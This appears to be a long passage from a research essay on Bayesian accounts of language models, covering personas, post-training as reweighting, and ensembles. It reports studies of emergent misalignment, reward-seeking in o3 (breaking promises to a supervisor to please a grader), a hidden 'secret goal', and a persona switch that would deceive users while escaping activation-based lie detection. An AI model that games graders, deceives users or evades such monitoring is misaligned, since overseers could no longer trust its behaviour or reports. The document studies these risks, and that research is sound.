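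An exact mixture over fixed personas would not drift in a consistent direction when conditioned on its own samples. The observed drift might reflect ordinary changes in style as a debate continues, or a departure from Bayesian prediction. Ko and Geiping measured text, not beliefs about personas, so their results don't distinguish these explanations.

### Output as an intervention

A model that treats its own choices as evidence can form false beliefs about the world. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. Someone who watches the expert open box 1 can correctly infer that the prize is there. If the model imitates the expert without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random. But if it then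 treats its own choice like the expert's, it becomes certain that it has found the prize, when the chance is only one half. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

Their correction treats the model's own action as an intervention, written do(a), meaning that the model chose the action without access to the hidden variable that guided the expert. Let θ be that hidden variable, a the action and o what happens next. The two ways of updating are

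P(θ|a,o) ∝ P(θ) P(a|θ) P(o|θ,a)

P(θ|do(a),o) ∝ P(θ) P(o|θ,a)

The correction removes the term P(a|θ), the evidence an expert's choice would have carried. The model can still learn from the consequences of its action.

In a second example, the best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chooses the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose a model starts with no information, tries machine 3 and wins nothing. If it counts its own choice as evidence, the probability that machine 3 is best rises from 20% to 33%, despite the loss. With the correction, it falls to 8%. Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs of each method. Two of the uncorrected runs settled on the wrong machine, while all three corrected runs mostly chose the best one by the end.

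In a conversation, θ might be something about the user that the model cannot see, such as their intention. If a model guesses that someone is a beginner and gives a simple explanation, the user's next message is evidence about whether the guess was right, but the model's own explanation is not. Ortega and colleagues note that the difference between the two updates is small when such outside evidence is informative and can be large when it is ambiguous.

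Whether the correction should apply to the model's own persona depends on what determines that persona. Ortega and colleagues point out that an action can legitimately settle a hidden variable if it comes before the variable and causes it. A character invented during a story is arguably like this, because the words on the page make the character sarcastic. If the model ignored that evidence, B's probability would stay at 5% after every sarcastic remark, and the character would have no consistent manner. But if developers have already decided what the Assistant is like, a chance sarcastic remark is not evidence that they made it sarcastic.

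To train a model to make the correction, Ortega and colleagues propose a method in which the model chooses an action and an expert who knows θ then shows what they would have done. The loss depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's action, but the model's own action stays in the history. Recorded text alone is not enough to teach the correction, because it does not show what the same expert would have done after the model chose differently.

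Post-training makes models respond differently to their own text. G. and Lindsey gave five post-trained models answers to the same 20 questions and found that every model had the lowest entropy on its own answers. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed almost no such difference. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude models usually disowned words that researchers had inserted into their replies. When the researchers also added a representation of the inserted word to the model's earlier activations, the model claimed to have meant it.

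A model must recognise its own output before it can treat that output as an intervention, but it could recognise the output without treating it that way. The lower entropy means these models continue their own text with more confidence. G. and Lindsey did not test whether the models discount that text as evidence about a persona or a user.

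## Whether later training only reweights the personas

A network gets its range of personas from pretraining, but the models people use have also had post-training. This later training might change only how probable each persona is, or it might alter the personas themselves or produce behaviour that belongs to none of them. Marks and colleagues call the strict form of reweighting the "fine-tuning = conditioning" view. On this view, each training example is evidence about the writer, just as a line in a prompt is. Unlike a prompt, training stores the result in the network's weights, so it carries over to every later conversation.

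### The optimum of penalised reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on examples uses the same log loss as pretraining, so it is natural to compare it with conditioning. Reinforcement learning looks less like inference because it scores the model's own outputs. But *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) showed that the optimum of one widely used form is a Bayesian posterior.

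If models are judged only by the expected reward of the texts they write, the best one puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. It would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because a model that sometimes writes a lower-scoring text gets less reward on average. Researchers have seen milder versions, with repetitive and less fluent output, in tasks from translation to code generation.

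Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from the original model π0:

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β D(π‖π0)

The expectation is over texts that π generates, D is the KL divergence and β sets the size of the penalty. Now define a new distribution

π\*(x) = π0(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives r(x) = β log π\*(x) − β log π0(x) + β log Z. When we substitute this into J, the terms in π0 cancel and leave

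J(π) = β log Z − β D(π‖π\*)

Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short version of this proof and notes that the same argument justifies variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior.

The formula for π\* has the form of Bayes' rule, with π0 as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) as the evidence. This evidence is unusual because developers set its strength when they choose β. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that a strong penalty makes the update modest. At the opposite extreme, a simple ban on curses gives every text containing one a probability of zero and leaves the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged.

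The formula reweights texts, which is not the same as reweighting personas. In the earlier mixture, persona A has a probability of 95% and is sarcastic 10% of the time, while persona B has a probability of 5% and is sarcastic 80% of the time. If the reward is 1 for a reply without sarcasm and 0 for a sarcastic one, and β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the probability of every reply without sarcasm by e², or about 7.4, before rescaling.

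| | Original model | Optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of persona B | 5% | 1.7% |
| Sarcasm when A writes | 10% | 1.5% |
| Sarcasm when B writes | 80% | 35% |
| Sarcasm overall | 13.5% | 2.1% |

Changing only the probabilities of A and B cannot bring sarcasm below 10%, A's own rate. The optimum reaches 2.1% because it also changes what A writes. Even perfectly Bayesian post-training therefore alters the personas, unless all the texts a given persona might write earn the same reward.

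The optimum also gives zero probability to any text that has zero probability under π0, but this is a weak restriction because language models give almost every text some probability. If a text starts with a probability of one in a million and earns 20β more reward than every other text, its odds under the optimum are about 485 to 1, because e²⁰ is about 485 million. Reweighting in the mathematical sense can therefore produce behaviour that nobody would have seen in the base model.

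Real training may stop well short of π\*. Korbak and colleagues note that the network may be unable to represent it exactly. Reinforcement learning also has to sample a behaviour before it can reward it, and a one-in-a-million text would probably not appear in 100,000 samples. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates how the starting point shapes the result, including "rich-get-richer" dynamics. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the original.

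In experiments by Bai and colleagues, expected reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. Korbak and colleagues also mention this pattern, which their account does not yet explain. The formula for π\* implies it for small departures from the original model, because the gain in reward then grows with 1/β and the divergence with 1/β². But the formula doesn't guarantee the pattern for larger departures, and Bai and colleagues saw it throughout training.

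Finally, the derivation assumes a fixed reward. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, rate its own answers from 0 to 9 and used the rating as the reward. Sixty runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, each with one of two wordings for the rating request. All ended somewhat differently. Some models claimed human-like feelings, and one identified itself as the Guardian Angel of China. Because the model giving the ratings changed during training, these runs had no single optimum to approach. Zhong describes the work as mostly a toy project.

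### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known evidence for reweighting is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broad harmful behaviour. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about unrelated subjects, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Misaligned answers made up 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a larger set of 48. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course.

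Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of person would write such a reply. Suppose a malicious programmer adds a vulnerability half the time and a conscientious one does so 1% of the time. Each insecure example multiplies the odds that the programmer is malicious by 50. If the user has asked for insecure code, both programmers will nearly always supply it, so the example is almost no evidence of character.

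This reasoning also explains inoculation prompting, which two groups introduced in 2025. When developers cannot keep an unwanted behaviour out of the training examples, they change the prompts to request it. Marks and colleagues report that a model trained this way on insecure code does not become broadly misaligned, although it learns from the same replies as a model trained with the original prompts. The difference would be hard to explain from the replies alone.

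Similar effects occur with traits unrelated to malice. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were writing in the nineteenth century. In a 2023 experiment by Berglund and colleagues, a model trained on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German" responded in German when told to act as Pangolin. The training included no examples of German replies, so the descriptions of the character had changed how the model played it.

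If post-training selects among personas that already exist, changing the pretraining text should change the finished assistant. Tice and colleagues tested this in 2026 by increasing the share of pretraining text that described AI systems behaving badly or well. According to Marks and colleagues, the post-trained assistants behaved correspondingly worse or better. Marks and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a private thought about hiding its "secret goal", and the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. That goal is a stock example in stories about dangerous AI, and it is hard to see how post-training would have rewarded it.

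These results show that the prior affects the outcome, as the reweighting view predicts. But they don't show that post-training adds nothing new, because a model that learned new behaviour on top of its old personas would also be influenced by them.

### Persona features inside the network

More direct evidence comes from the activations. In 2025, Wang and colleagues studied emergent misalignment in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into separate features. Marks and colleagues report that several features became more active in the misaligned models. The most influential was a "toxic persona" feature, which also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Strengthening this feature increased misaligned behaviour, and suppressing it reduced that behaviour. The harmful fine-tuning thus seems to have built on something the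 model had learned from stories and quotations.

Nadaf looked for such a structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same reply twice, once after a prompt describing a reckless speaker and once after a prompt describing a cautious one. Because the reply was identical, any difference in the activations came from the description of the speaker. For each of four subject areas, Nadaf summarised these differences as a persona subspace of four directions in the 5,120-dimensional activation space. The average overlap between areas was 0.51, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones score below 0.001.

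Nadaf then removed the subspace from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run. The rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Adding the subspace to the original model, without any fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

Another result fits the idea that training examples are evidence about character. When Nadaf spread a fixed amount of bad data over four subject areas, broad misalignment increased. Someone who gives bad medical advice may not know medicine, but bad advice in four unrelated fields suggests a more general disposition.

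The study has important limits. Its starting model had already been through post-training, so the subspace may not date from pretraining. Removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it is less clear that the subspace specifically spreads that behaviour to other subjects. In Nadaf's own runs, the framing of the code did not have the effect that Betley and colleagues found. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for models trained on the same code in an educational frame. The first training step pushed the model slightly further towards misaligned answers with the insecure code than with the educational version, but ordinary chat data pushed it further still.

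If post-training only reweights personas, unwanted ones should also remain available afterward, and a suitable prompt should bring them back. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, confirmed this for several personas. For example, when prompts asked Llama-3.1-8B to be impolite, its replies averaged about 3.8 for impoliteness on a scale from 0 to 4. A standard unlearning method then made the model much worse at reproducing its earlier impolite replies, but its new replies still averaged about 3.7, so the persona did not depend on those particular texts.

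Li and colleagues had more success with a method that trains the activations themselves away from a persona. It consistently suppressed five unwanted personas in six models, but moderately reduced the models' general ability. Further training can therefore make a persona hard to reach with new prompts. It is difficult to tell from a model's behavior whether the training has removed the persona or only made it extremely improbable.

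### Changes that reweighting does not easily explain

Post-training also creates some internal features that the base model lacks. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Minder and colleagues in which these made up less than 1% of the features. They often concern refusals, responses to false information or questions about the model's emotions. But refusing is one of the main ways an assistant differs from a base model, so the small share may understate how much has changed.

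A coin-flip experiment shows a change outside the Assistant's own replies. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user promises to set one of two tasks, depending on the flip. Heads leads to a harmless problem about dice, and tails to planning the poisoning of a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model continues the user's text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, with different tasks and with the sides swapped, the model consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred. Its base model typically gave each side a probability of about 50%.

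The outcome of a fair coin flip doesn't depend on what the Assistant would like to do, so the base model's prediction was better. The formula for π\* doesn't explain the change, because post-training rewards the Assistant's replies and doesn't score the user's words. Training on the replies must have changed predictions about other text as a side effect. Post-training therefore does more than decide which character speaks in the Assistant's turn.

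Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that harmful fine-tuning can also damage a model's ability to represent different characters and keep them apart. They fine-tuned four models on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code. Each model answered 30 questions about moral values as each of 100 characters, answering every question ten times per character. If the training had only made a malicious Assistant more probable, a model told to play a retired teacher, for example, should still have answered as that teacher would.

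Instead, the answers moved towards the ends of the rating scale. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at either extreme rose from 19% to 73%, compared with 48% after training on secure code. The same character also became less consistent. Costa and Vicente's measure of repeatability fell by 75% on average, but it also fell by 60% after training on secure code, so much of the drop comes from fine-tuning in general. Loss of ability doesn't seem to be the cause, since none of the models scored detectably lower on a test of general knowledge and GPT-4o still looked up numbers in a table without error.

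In this experiment, the characters' average answers moved further apart, by 70% on Costa and Vicente's measure. A defender of reweighting might say that the malicious persona had mixed into every character, but that would pull the averages closer together. A shift towards a more extreme version of every character would fit better. That could still count as reweighting, but it would affect every character, whereas the original hypothesis was that training selects a darker Assistant and leaves the other characters unchanged.

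There is also evidence that emergent misalignment does not always produce the same character. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six kinds of harmful data, then asked each model whether a description of an aligned or a misaligned AI suited it better. Models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned description in 96 to 100% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice chose the aligned description every time, even though the legal and security models were among the most harmful. When the model trained on insecure code was shown one of its harmful answers alongside an alternative, it picked the harmful answer as its own only 14% of the time, compared with 97% for its harmless answers.

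This counts against a single malicious persona, but not necessarily against reweighting. A dishonest person would also claim to be trustworthy, and a careless one might believe it. But we can find a persona to fit almost any pattern after the fact, and Weckauff and colleagues note that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent the resulting persona will be. Their preliminary analysis suggests that harmful behaviour and self-description depend on nearly unrelated directions in the activations, so training may be able to change one without much effect on the other.

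### Whether reinforcement learning produces a constant goal

Most of this evidence comes from fairly small amounts of fine-tuning, and large-scale reinforcement learning could have a different effect. Marks and colleagues point out that networks can learn superhuman chess and Go from random weights through reinforcement learning. These networks have no human games to imitate, so their goal-directed behaviour cannot come from a persona.

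The formula for π\* gives some idea of which traits reinforcement learning will favour. As 1/β increases from zero, the average level of any trait changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward, even if the reward function doesn't explicitly include that trait. Suppose a model reasons about how it will be graded in 10% of its attempts, and those attempts earn 0.2 more reward on average. If that advantage stays constant, raising 1/β from 0 to 10 multiplies the odds of such reasoning by e², or about 7.4, and its share of attempts rises to 45%.

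*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this effect with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread under natural selection. In a small artificial example, a trait that did not affect the reward became more common when it tended to accompany high-quality actions and less common when it tended to accompany poor ones. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues introduce a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for describing quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common. They tested it on several models and training set-ups. They aim to find the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can address the cause.

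Training in many environments favors a trait that can earn reward in all of them, such as working out what the grader will reward, over a trick that works in only one coding task. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to support the hypothesis that more diverse reinforcement learning makes this kind of reward-seeking more likely. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very improbable and still dominate after training if the environments are diverse enough. One comment on *Physics of RL* adds the condition that what an AI model learns in one environment has to transfer to the others.

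Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured this tendency in a large model. The difficulty is the same as in CoinRun. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that aims to please the grader behaves exactly like one that shares the developers' aims. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, while the other set reversed these preferences. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behaved, so the copies could not simply imitate a described model.

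Both preferences had to be included because, in preliminary tests that gave only one party's preference, the models often inferred that everyone else shared it. Højmark and colleagues also avoided stating the preferences in a prompt, because a capable model might not treat them as true or might recognise that it was being tested.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which it did so:

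| Version of o3 | Grader rewards task completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version's behaviour thus depended much more on the preferences attributed to the grader. The trend was similar in 14 coding evaluations, where the documents concerned style choices such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and leadership, while their choices between other parties changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, training the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on its tasks raised the average shift in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points.

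A single aim, to do what the grader rewards, explains why one of the two late copies is honest and the other is willing to break its word, although their behaviour alone would suggest opposite goals. Reinforcement learning may therefore produce a stable goal that leads to different behaviour depending on the model's beliefs. That goal could still belong to a persona, since an ambitious student who cares only about marks would behave in much the same way.

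It also does not show that the goal holds in every context. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input. They suggest that a model might try to satisfy users in ordinary conversation and think about graders only in tasks that resemble its training. Even in evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 versions took actions aimed at the grader in only 39 to 42% of transcripts. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently depending on whether they are easy to cheat in, a distinction that a context-dependent strategy would need.

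The effect may also depend on the model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Olmo's training may have differed from o3's in amount or kind, so both results can be right. The evidence from o3 seems to fit the description in Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, which calls the misalignment of current models "still somewhat incoherent", but increasingly directed at scoring well in training and evaluations.

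Reward-seeking also makes it harder to correct a model with evidence about character. Højmark and colleagues note that training on open cheating has increased misaligned behaviour elsewhere, and that inoculation prompting only partly reduces this. Ordinary safety training may not help either. If a model already does what it thinks the grader wants, correcting it may teach it more about the grader and leave its aim unchanged.

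### From a neutral simulator to an agent of its own

Marks and colleagues arrange the possible views by how much agency they attribute to the network itself. The operating system view, at one end, is that the network is only a simulator and all goal-directed behaviour comes from its characters, including the Assistant. On this view, post-training may change the character or add something like a filter on the output, but it does not create a new agent.

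At the other end is the "shoggoth" view, named after an alien monster from horror fiction. In this view, the network is an agent with its own, possibly incomprehensible, goals, and it plays the Assistant only because this serves them. In an unusual enough situation, it could drop the role. If this were true, knowing every trait of the Assistant would not be enough to predict the system's behavior.

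The router view falls between the two. The network always speaks as some persona, but its way of choosing one can serve a separate goal, as with the assistant that switched personas to keep users engaged. In another example from Marks and colleagues, a model has learned to play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers then train the model to answer questions well but deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob, who would be telling the truth, whenever the Olympics come up. The system as a whole would deceive the user either way, but a search for signs of lying in the activations might find nothing if the model switched to Bob.

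The network might also simulate an actor with human-like motives who plays the Assistant. Or it might simulate a whole story in which a helpful assistant gradually becomes corrupt because such stories often go that way. The Assistant would not have planned the change, so examining its intentions early in the conversation would give no warning.

The coin-flip result fits several of these views. On the shoggoth view, the network itself has acquired the Assistant's preferences. On the operating system view, the Assistant's traits could have spread to the other characters, including the user. On the narrative view, post-training has made the network assign more probability to stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like. That last explanation is a kind of reweighting, but of whole documents instead of personas.

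A model's behavior outside the usual chat format provides some evidence against a strong shoggoth view. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file, as a base model might well have done. An agent with stable goals of its own would probably show them there too, at least sometimes, but one that rarely acted on its goals would be hard to detect this way.

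The evidence is also mixed on how much post-training can add. Marks and colleagues cite work by Guo and colleagues, who found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data, which suggests that post-training mostly draws out existing abilities. But Donoway and colleagues found that small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire abilities that their base versions lacked. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would give a network more opportunity to develop agency outside its personas. They had not noticed the Assistant's character becoming a worse guide to behaviour during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training, but they think this could plausibly change.

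## Whether an internal mixture replaces an ensemble of networks

The claim that an internal mixture makes an ensemble unnecessary depends on three premises:

1. A trained language model approximates a posterior predictive over hidden variables.
2. These hidden variables include the goals that the training data left open.
3. The model gives each of those goals about the same probability as an ensemble would.

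If all three are true, an ensemble adds nothing to the prediction, because each network in it already makes the same prediction as their average. The experiments with coin flips and small transformers support the first premise reasonably well for familiar kinds of context, but much less for unusual ones. The other two are harder to establish, because a network can predict text very well and still have a single goal for its own actions.

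### Two levels of uncertainty

The average over networks and the internal mixture fit into one formula:

p(y|x,D) = ∫ [Σ p(y|z,x,w) p(z|x,w)] p(w|D) dw

The symbols are the same as in the earlier average over networks, except that x is now the context and z is a hidden variable, such as a goal. The sum in brackets is the internal mixture of a single network. In that sum, p(z|x,w) is the probability the network assigns to z in context x, so it describes the network's selection rule. The integral is the average over networks that an ensemble estimates.

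One network can replace the ensemble if the sum in brackets is about the same for every plausible w. The formula doesn't guarantee this. Two networks may include the same goals and predict the same actions for someone with each goal, yet assign different probabilities to those goals in a given context. Inferences from the same context can differ widely, as when the two regression predictors estimated slopes of 1.00 and 0.39 from the same ten points.

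Ling, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for In-Context Learning of Large Language Models*, use a similar two-level formula, but their probability of the hidden concept depends on the prompt and not on the weights. Networks with different weights can therefore differ in what they predict from a concept, but not in how probable they make each concept given the prompt. In practice, they vary how a single network generates its answers instead of training several networks. They also call the Bayesian account of in-context learning "more of a hypothesis". Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, separate uncertainty from having too few examples in the prompt from uncertainty inherent in the task. Both kinds belong to the inner level of the formula.

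Suppose that only two networks are plausible, that they are equally probable, and that a new context forces a choice between goals G1 and G2. One network gives G1 a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, so their average is 0.5. If both had given it 0.5, the average would have been the same. To distinguish such cases, Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, uses a standard measure based on entropy:

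uncertainty between networks = H(average prediction) − average of H(each network's prediction)

An even split between two outcomes has an entropy of 1 bit, and a split of 0.9 to 0.1 has an entropy of 0.47 bits. When the two networks give an outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their average is an even split, and 0.53 bits of its 1 bit of entropy come from their disagreement. When both give 0.5, the average is the same, but none of its entropy comes from disagreement.

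| First network | Second network | Average | Total uncertainty (bits) | Within networks | Between networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the networks agree because both favour G2, even if the training data fit G1 equally well. An ensemble of CoinRun agents that all run right would be an example.

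The difference between the levels matters once a developer deploys one of the networks. If 1,000 separate conversations all reached the same new context, a network with an even internal mixture would pursue each goal in about 500 of them. One of the opposed networks would pursue G1 in about 900 or about 100 of them, depending on which network came out of training.

### Goals that fine-tuning leaves open

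The case for replacement is strongest for a language model, because its pretraining text describes most of the goals that people can put into words. Suppose the pretraining text includes both honest advisers and flatterers, and the model starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the adviser being honest. Developers then fine-tune it on 10,000 replies that both kinds of adviser would have given with the same probability. If fine-tuning acts like conditioning, these replies leave the odds at 3 to 1. The single network therefore keeps both possibilities open, and when a user later asks a question whose honest answer is unwelcome, it would flatter with a probability of one quarter.

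A single model with an internal mixture would do better than an ensemble whose members had all become sycophantic. It would also cost much less than training many networks.

Exact conditioning depends only on the prior and the examples. It uses no random numbers, and the order of independent examples doesn't matter. If fine-tuning were exact conditioning, every run with the same pretrained model and the same data would end with the same odds. Variation between runs is a sign that fine-tuning has done something other than exact conditioning.

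In theory, we should expect some variation, because the fine-tuning data contain no case where honesty and flattery lead to different replies. A model that has drifted to odds of 1 to 99 can have the same training loss as one still at 3 to 1, so the loss does not directly correct the drift. A penalty for departing from the pretrained model does not solve this, because it applies only to contexts that come up in training.

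The mixture may also lack some of the goals that fit the data. In CoinRun, the actor and the critic learned different substitutes for the coin, and neither closely matched a goal that a person would think of. Someone who thinks the mixture can replace an ensemble could reply that a language model can combine familiar ideas into a goal it has not read about in exactly that form. Some of the goals that worry researchers most, such as doing whatever the grader rewards, are also easy to describe.

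A harder problem is that a model can portray many goals without being uncertain about which one to pursue. For example, it may write convincing flatterers in fiction but never flatter anyone as the Assistant. Its mixture then includes the flatterer but gives it almost no probability in ordinary use. Developers may want exactly that for a flatterer, but an honest adviser could also end up with almost no probability. The best reply is that evidence can still raise a small probability, but it can't make the network pursue a goal that the network cannot represent.

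### Repeated runs on the same data

The classic evidence of variation between runs is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019). The researchers fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained language model, 100 times on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. On test sentences like those in training, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers also tested them on pairs in which the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On these pairs, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

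Accuracy can exaggerate such differences, because a network that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.49 scores 0%, while one that always gives it 0.51 scores 100%. But later work suggests that the networks had learned different rules. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the more successful networks used syntax, while the others relied on something close to checking which words appear. Juneja and colleagues found that the two groups also occupy separate basins, which are regions of low loss in weight space with higher loss between them.

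All 100 runs started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the order of the data and the random starting values of a new output layer. Exact conditioning would have produced 100 identical networks. However, these networks were learning to assign labels instead of predicting text, and they did so through a layer with no pretraining, so their training was only loosely comparable to conditioning.

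Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, studied networks that continued to predict text. They pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The transformers differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. Each city appeared only as a code, so a network had to infer the cities' locations from the statements. They then fine-tuned every network to calculate angles between lines joining cities. Each training example used cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and the test combined cities from both groups.

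The final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed groups ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Networks that failed on the mixed groups did as well as the others on familiar examples, where the median score was 0.89. Only two of the 27 networks with the lowest pretraining loss were among the 15 that generalised best.

Yang and Park then tried to give two poor networks the abilities of a good one. Training the poor networks to match the good one's predictions on pretraining text made the predictions more similar, but accuracy on the mixed groups stayed at 0.07. Training them to match its internal activations instead raised accuracy to 0.28 and 0.27. Two networks can therefore have similar mixtures on ordinary text and still learn different things from the same later examples.

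A defender could object that the match was incomplete, because the networks still disagreed about the most likely next token around 16% of the time. The test also measures an ability rather than a choice between goals, and a network that fails it may lack a map that joins the two groups of cities. Yang and Park saw variation in real language models too, though less. After they fine-tuned Pythia models from different pretraining seeds to combine facts about invented people and places, accuracy on new combinations ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 for models with 160 million parameters and from 0.30 to 0.54 for models with 410 million.

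### Neighbouring checkpoints

Selection rules can vary even within one training run. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. One of their prompts contains three arithmetic problems with their correct answers, which are 1, 2 and 3, followed by the problem 68 − 60. Two hypotheses fit these examples. If the answers count upwards, the next is 4, and if they solve the problems, it is 8.

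On problems of this kind, the model OLMo3-32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its results on common benchmarks were stable over the same period. The swings also appeared in the probabilities the model assigned to the two answers, so a threshold in the scoring does not explain them.

In another test, on personas, Wen and colleagues filled the context with 90 to 102 questions and answers about a historical figure, each too general to identify the person by itself. When the figure was Hitler, OLMo3-32B gave the right name about 90% of the time from 2 trillion training tokens onwards. But its accuracy on further questions, such as his doctor's name, swung between 20% and 95% across neighbouring checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The model identified the persona fairly reliably, but how much this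 affected its other answers varied from checkpoint to checkpoint.

Fine-tuning on the same insecure code also affected checkpoints differently, making some more misaligned and others slightly safer. In a separate comparison, the researchers gave two checkpoints the same general post-training, then tested whether they stayed aligned when given the beginning of a harmful reply to continue. The earlier checkpoint scored 53% for robustness and the later one 21%.

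A single further training step had almost no effect on these behaviours, so ordinary fluctuation during training is not the cause. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow ways of solving a problem compete for the network's limited capacity, and that recent data determine which kind prevails. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not eliminate them. An ensemble would average the checkpoints' predictions instead. A checkpoint that did badly on one dataset often did well on another, so developers could not easily find one checkpoint with the best selection rule for every context.

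These checkpoints had seen different amounts of data, so their disagreement is not purely chance. But the later ones had trained on nearly the same text in a random order, and it is hard to see why 20 billion more tokens of that text should make a Bayesian reverse its judgement twice.

### Seeds and emergent misalignment

For misaligned personas, repeated fine-tuning of the same model gives more consistent results. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code with two random seeds each and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Two models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and three with only one. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, lost 2.06 points on a ten-point alignment scale with one seed and 0.99 with the other, and only the larger loss was statistically significant.

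This count is weaker evidence of disagreement than it appears, because the insecure code made alignment worse on both seeds in all five models, and two similar results can fall on either side of a significance threshold. The length of training had a clearer effect. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the insecure-code task by step 8 of about 40, before any significant broad misalignment appeared. So two copies of a model can be about equally good at the task they were trained on and still behave very differently on other tasks.

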